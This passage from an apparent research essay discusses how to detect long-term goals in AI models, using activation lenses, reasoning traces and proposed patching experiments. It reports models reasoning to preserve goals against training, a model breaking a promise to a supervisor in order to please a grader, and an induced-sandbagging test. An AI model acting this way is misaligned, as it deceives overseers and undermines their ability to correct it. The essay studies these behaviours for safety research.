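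Researchers read a new activation by multiplying it by J_ℓ and passing the result to the part of the model that normally converts final activations into scores for words. A word ranks highly if, across many contexts, that kind of activation makes the model more likely to say it, immediately or later. J_ℓ is averaged over many texts because a table from a single text would also reflect how the model happens to use the concept in that text.

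In a model much like the one in the auditing study, trained to score well with biased reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These readings can reveal something about a model's objective that doesn't appear in its answers.

The paper also provides causal evidence that such concepts can affect behaviour. After a model was trained to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of these words largely reversed the improvement.

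But the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several tokens to express. Critics also expect the averaging to make these directions noisy, so that the lens misses some concepts and reports others that aren't there. They think this is a bigger problem for interventions than for reading, because adding or removing a noisy direction also changes things unrelated to the concept. The results of some interventions also have a simpler explanation. If removing "fictional" stops a model from writing that a test is fictional, the change in what it writes could alter its later behaviour, whatever it had represented before. Nor does the lens show how the model computed the concepts it detects.

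The average over t′ is the main problem for measuring a goal horizon. It combines effects on the next token with effects on much later tokens, so a high rank for "reward" doesn't show when the model might output the word. Even a separate table for each distance would measure only distance in tokens. When a model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which indicate progress through the task but not how long its results will matter. "Reward" could equally refer to the score for the current answer or to something the model would try to get years later.

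### Written reasoning about later models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can connect a present action to a distant outcome much more explicitly than a single word or a value signal can. The essay *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* says there is evidence that models sometimes adjust their behaviour because of how it will affect later versions, which they may describe as their future selves. A model might reason this way to protect goals it believes its developers wanted, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

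A goal that extends beyond the training episode could produce this kind of reasoning. The robot that goes to location A to reach location B later accepts a worse result now because of how training would otherwise change it. Text that describes such a trade-off states the action, the later outcome and the reason for preferring it. A researcher would struggle to recover all three from activations with current methods. How far ahead the goal extends is still unclear, though, because a later version might be one training step or several product releases away.

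The text also doesn't show that the later outcome determined the action. The model might have acted the same way without the reasoning, or it might have repeated an argument about AI systems from its training data. Researchers could test this by removing or changing the passage about future models and checking whether the action changes. Even if it does, the model might be following an immediate rule, such as doing what its developers would want, and considering future models only because the rule seems to require it.

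*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes consequence knowledge, which is whether a model can explain what an action would cause, from consequence salience, which is whether that knowledge affects what the model does. After a long effort to get past an obstacle, an agent may take a damaging action even though it can describe the damage. Written reasoning is good evidence of consequence knowledge, but a goal horizon depends on consequence salience.

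Reasoning can also be hard to interpret even when researchers have all of it. OpenAI studied models' reasoning about how their tests and training worked, which it calls metagaming. By the end of one period of reinforcement learning, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. This matters because a model can choose an action for the effect on its successors only if it believes it is in training.

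## When a represented future is evidence of a goal

Evidence of lookahead can support a conclusion about goals if researchers add other kinds of evidence. The strongest argument of this kind has four premises about an outcome that would happen at a later time, t:

1. The network represents the outcome and when it would happen.
2. Changing that representation changes what the network chooses.
3. The change in the choice depends on how good or bad the outcome is, and not only on how likely or feasible it is.
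4. The outcome doesn't stand in for something earlier, such as a judge's approval now, an instruction or a familiar pattern in text.

If all four are true, the system's goal horizon reaches at least t.

The earlier formula for choice explains why. Suppose a researcher changes how good the outcome at t is by Δu and leaves everything else alone. The value of the option that leads to it changes by

p · w(t) · Δu

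where p is the probability the system gives to the outcome and w(t) is the weight it gives to that time. If the choice changes as a result, the product isn't zero, so w(t) isn't zero.

The outcome might matter only as a means to something else. Someone who wants $50,000 in ten years may want it only to buy a house. Because causes come before their effects, the house must come after the money, so the person's goal horizon is longer than ten years. But the *expectation* of a later event can be a means to an earlier one. A bank might lend someone money today because it expects them to inherit $50,000 in ten years, and a borrower who cares only about this week would then have a reason to think about the inheritance. The argument needs its last premise to exclude cases like this.

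### Does the network represent the outcome and its date?

Suppose a model has to choose between two sites for a town. In the prompt, a dam above one site will fail in 30 years and a bridge to the other will open in 5. A probe may find the dam and the number 30 in the activations, but the model could represent both without connecting them. Researchers could swap the numbers and check whether the activations for the dam now encode the 5.

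A distant reward can shape behaviour without any such representation, as it did for the Q-learning agent in the corridor. The argument therefore applies only to systems that look ahead when they choose, not to those that act on stored values.

### Does changing it change the choice?

Information that a probe can read may have no effect on the network's output, as Ma and Rui found for rhymes in most models. An effect can also be real but too small to change which option the network picks. In one of the puzzles where Leela found the right move and then dropped it, Sandmann and colleagues removed the attention weight that links move 3 to move 1, and the probability of the right move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela would have played a different move either way, so researchers should measure probabilities as well as final choices.

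An edit might also change the choice by damaging the computation in general. A useful control is to make the same kind of edit to the representation of an outcome that both options lead to. Changing how good that outcome is should not affect which option the system prefers, so a large effect would mean the edit is changing something besides the outcome's value.

### Is it about how good the outcome is, or how likely?

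Doubling the probability p in the formula has the same effect as doubling Δu, so a system that now assigns a higher probability to an outcome looks like one that has come to value it more. A change in feasibility also looks like a change in value. When a deadline led the small Qwen3 model to give up the ten-year payment, the payment was worth as much as before but could no longer arrive in time.

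Researchers can distinguish doubt about an outcome from weight given to it by making the outcome bad. Suppose a plan will flood a valley in twenty years. In one version of the prompt the flood creates a reservoir that a town needs, in another it makes no difference to anyone, and in a third it destroys the town's farms. If the model only came to doubt that the flood would happen, the plan should become about as attractive as in the neutral version. Doubt can't make it less attractive than that, because a probability can't fall below zero. If the model gives weight to the harm, the plan should become less attractive than in the neutral version.

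This test assumes that the system's goals match the researcher's view of what is good, but those goals might have nothing to do with farms. The description of the flood may also change the forecast, since people are more likely to finish a useful project. Researchers would have to measure the forecast separately and show that it stayed the same.

### Does the outcome stand in for something earlier?

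A pension adviser charges a fee today for a plan that covers the next thirty years. The adviser forecasts the client's income in year thirty and recommends a different fund if it would be too low. The adviser therefore represents a distant outcome, and the recommendation depends on how good that outcome is. But an adviser who cared only about today's fee would do the same, because a client who sees a bad forecast won't pay. To distinguish this adviser from one who cares about the client's retirement, we could see what each offers a client who looks only at the first five years. The adviser who wants the fee would offer a plan that does well for five years and badly afterwards.

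Even then, an adviser who refused to offer the bad plan might be thinking of the client's repeat business next year. An earlier goal like this could fall anywhere between now and year thirty, so researchers who rule out today's fee have ruled out only one possibility.

Training can put an AI system in the adviser's position. In reinforcement learning, training often strengthens each action according to its return, the sum of the discounted rewards from then on:

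G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses systems that want only a high return on their current action. It also describes a training method that adds an overseer's approval of an action's long-term effects directly to that action's return. If developers reward a planner this way as soon as an overseer reads its plan, the planner benefits from representing year thirty of its plan accurately and from choosing plans that turn out well, even if it wants only the reward for this one action. Researchers could test the planner with plans whose worst effects the overseer cannot see.

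However, a reward for approval isn't always immediate. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may be part of one conversation or span several. If a model whose goal is approval treats its whole deployment as one episode, that approval could be months away.

Language models also imitate the writers of the text they continue. Suppose a model is continuing the diary of a forester who plants oaks for the year 2150. If researchers replace its representation of a healthy forest with one of a diseased forest, the next entry may recommend different trees. The model might itself be giving weight to the year 2150, or it might be predicting what the forester would write. To help distinguish these, the researchers could put the same choice in the diary of a land speculator who intends to sell in the spring. If changing the representation of the distant forest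 no longer affects the recommendation, the earlier effect depended on the character.

Whether a model's goals are its own seems to make no practical difference as long as it keeps writing as the same character. If that character is a farsighted assistant, the model's actions will serve distant outcomes either way. But a new prompt could change the character, and with it the goal horizon, so a measurement made with one character may not hold for another.

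Instructions have a similar effect in some models. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) tested whether prompts that favour the present or the future shift models' choices between sooner and later rewards. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini adjusted their choices well, but the other models did not, and some, including GPT-4o, misinterpreted the prompts. When a model does adjust, its choice of a later reward may only reflect the prompt.

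A learned rule can also look like concern for the future. Developers train chat models to refuse to help build a bomb, even one that would not go off for ten years. A model might refuse to prevent the explosion, or because the request resembles others it learned to refuse.

### Separating motives by changing beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) shows how researchers can separate two motives that usually lead to the same behaviour: following the developers' intentions and getting a high score from the grader, the automatic process that grades a model's answers. Both motives produce the same answer whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict.

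They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a coding style, f, and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

grader gap = R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

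where R is how often the copy uses f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used documents because a model may disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

An earlier version of the experiment that gave models only one belief did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and adopted the style. An experiment on distant outcomes could go wrong in the same way. A model that learns that an outcome in year thirty is good may infer that whoever reads its answer now will approve of it. Making the distant outcome conflict with the reader's approval removes approval as an explanation for the model's behavior.

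The researchers also applied the method to honesty, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In the experiments on coding style, the gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less over the run, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

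This is good evidence that beliefs about approval affected what the model did, but it comes from one training run, and it doesn't show why the model wanted approval. A model might want approval for its own sake or as a way to get something later, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. In a follow-up essay, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the team suggests changing what models believe pleasing the grader leads to. If a model stopped pleasing graders once it believed they had no power over its long-term goal, approval was probably a means to that goal. The team thinks it more likely that current models want approval for its own sake.

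### Why the argument gives only a lower bound

Evidence that an outcome in year ten affects a choice says nothing about year eleven. Failing to find an effect in year eleven doesn't set a limit either, for several reasons:

- The outcome may have been too small, since even the impatient agent in the earlier example would have waited for a large enough reward.
- It may have been the wrong kind of outcome. A system might give no weight to money in ten years but a lot to whether it is still running then.
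- The edit may have missed a second copy of the information, or the distant outcome may affect the choice through stored values.
- The system may be seeking approval now for the sake of something later. The outcome in the test then has no effect of its own, although the system's goals extend well beyond it.

Fitting a curve to the effects at shorter delays can show where the weight reaches zero only if the weight falls smoothly with delay, and it may not. Suppose a system's goal is to win a prize that judges will award in year ten for the state of a garden on that day. If there is time to repair any damage, the garden's state in year five might have no effect on the system's choices, even though its state in year ten determines them completely.

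So the argument can show that a system has long-term goals, but not that it is short-sighted. This is inconvenient for anyone who wants to rely on short-sightedness for safety, because they need an upper limit on how far the system's goals extend.

### How the existing evidence compares

The table applies the four premises to the main findings on lookahead and time preference.

| Finding | Represents the outcome and its time | Changing it changes the choice | Effect depends on how good it is | Excludes earlier stand-ins |
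|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku | A word at the end of the next line | Yes | No evidence | No |
| Chess moves in Leela | A move two turns ahead | Yes | Partly | No |
| Box routes in Sokoban | The route, but only roughly the time | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Steering Qwen3-32B on money | The prompt states the delay | Yes, but the vector isn't tied to one outcome | Not separated from likelihood | No |

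The rhyme results are furthest from meeting the conditions. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions made Claude write lines leading to "green" even where that word ruined the rhyme, so they changed which word Claude aimed for but not how good that word was. A habit of completing rhyming text would also explain Claude's choice of word.

Jenner and colleagues changed chess positions so that a winning line failed. This changes whether the win is possible, but not the value Leela assigns to winning. Training also fitted Leela's move probabilities to a search program's choices, so imitation of that program remains a possible explanation.

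The Sokoban network has no prompt to follow and no human text to imitate, so neither can explain why it represents future moves. It treats routes that reach a target differently from routes that don't. But in the mechanism that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, obstacles erase parts of a route. This depends on whether the route is possible, not on how good its outcome is. The network earns a point for each box along the way, so an effect on a push 50 steps ahead may come from a nearer reward.

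Steering on money is the only case that involves calendar time. But doubts about whether a payment will arrive could explain the results, and the model was advising someone else.

### An experiment that would meet the conditions

A better experiment would keep the forecast the same at every delay and change only how good the outcome is. Suppose a model runs a simulated colony and has to choose between two machines. One makes a small amount of fuel today. The other makes a blue alloy after a delay, which ranges from one day to thirty years. The top of the prompt lists what the alloy does. In one version it repairs the air filters, in another it is useless, and in a third it poisons the water.

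The researchers would first check that the model predicts what each machine will make, when, and with what probability, and that its predictions are equally accurate at every delay. Otherwise, a weaker effect at thirty years could come from a poorer forecast. As a control, they would also include a by-product that both machines make.

Researchers would then run the useful and useless versions and patch activations from the useless one into the useful one. The best place to patch is a mention of the alloy after the list. The words there are identical in both versions, so the patch carries over what the model has computed about the alloy and not the wording of the list. The researchers would measure how far the patch lowers the log odds of choosing the alloy machine. A reduction of 2 would lower a probability of 50% to 12%. Patching from the poisonous version would show whether the model can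 become even less likely to choose the machine than it is when the alloy is useless.

The last step is to repeat the experiment after changing the model's beliefs about its overseer, as Højmark and colleagues did with graders. One copy of the model would learn that the overseer rewards plans that produce something useful, and another would learn that the overseer penalises such plans. The researchers would have to check that the second copy still expects the alloy to repair the filters.

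The numbers in this table are invented. They show the reduction in log odds for three imaginary models.

| Delay | Patient model | Impatient model | Approval-seeking model | Approval-seeking model, overseer's preference reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 month | 1.98 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 year | 1.80 | 0.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| 10 years | 0.70 | 0.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
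| 30 years | 0.08 | 0.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

Suppose the experiment can detect effects larger than 0.15, and that reversing the overseer's preference makes no difference to the patient and impatient models. The patient model then has a goal horizon of at least ten years, and the impatient model has one of at least a month. The patient model's effect at ten years is 35% of its effect at one day, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.90 per year (0.90^10 ≈ 0.35). Its effect at thirty years is real but too small to detect. If the alloy were ten times as valuable and the effect grew in proportion, the thirty-year effect would be about 0.85, and the lower bound on the patient model's goal horizon would rise to thirty years.

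The approval-seeking model looks the most farsighted of the three until the overseer's preference reverses and the model's preference reverses with it. Its effect doesn't shrink with delay because the overseer gives the score today, no matter when the alloy arrives.

Real models may have both motives, the outcome and the overseer's approval. If the effects of the outcome (o) and of approval (a) add up, the experiment measures o + a with the usual overseer and o − a with the reversed one. Results of 1.5 and −0.5 would mean that o is 0.5 and a is 1.0. Only o is evidence of a goal about the alloy itself, so researchers should plot o against delay. Other stand-ins, such as an instruction or a character in the text, would need similar tests.

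### Practical obstacles

Nobody has found where a language model represents how good a future outcome is, and the value signals researchers have found seem to follow the model's confidence in its current task. Without a known location, researchers could patch every layer at the words that describe the alloy's use, but that is almost the same as rewriting the prompt and would show little more than an ordinary test of behaviour.

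Goals may also change with the situation. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since a model might pay attention to graders when it writes code but not when it chats. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a 4-billion-parameter model became less patient when it wrote out its reasoning, while an 8-billion-parameter model became more patient. A lower bound from the colony experiment would therefore apply only to similar situations, and researchers would need to repeat the experiment in other situations before generalizing about the model.

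Strong edits can push a network outside its normal operation. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' experiments, steering had its largest reported effect at a strength of 50, and text quality was already deteriorating at 60. Mráz and Shenk think the same problem explains why their strongest push towards the long term made travel plans worse. Patching between two nearly identical prompts should disturb the network less, but the model's activations still represent a useless alloy while its prompt describes a useful one.

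Changing a model's beliefs through training has its own side effects. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes an attempt to teach the model Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. It sometimes did badly, but because it believed that the developers had already erased those abilities and that it was no longer clever enough to do well. Models also often failed to recall the new beliefs during a task, even when they could state them if asked. In the colony experiment, an approval-seeking model that failed to recall what it had learned about the overseer would look like a patient one.
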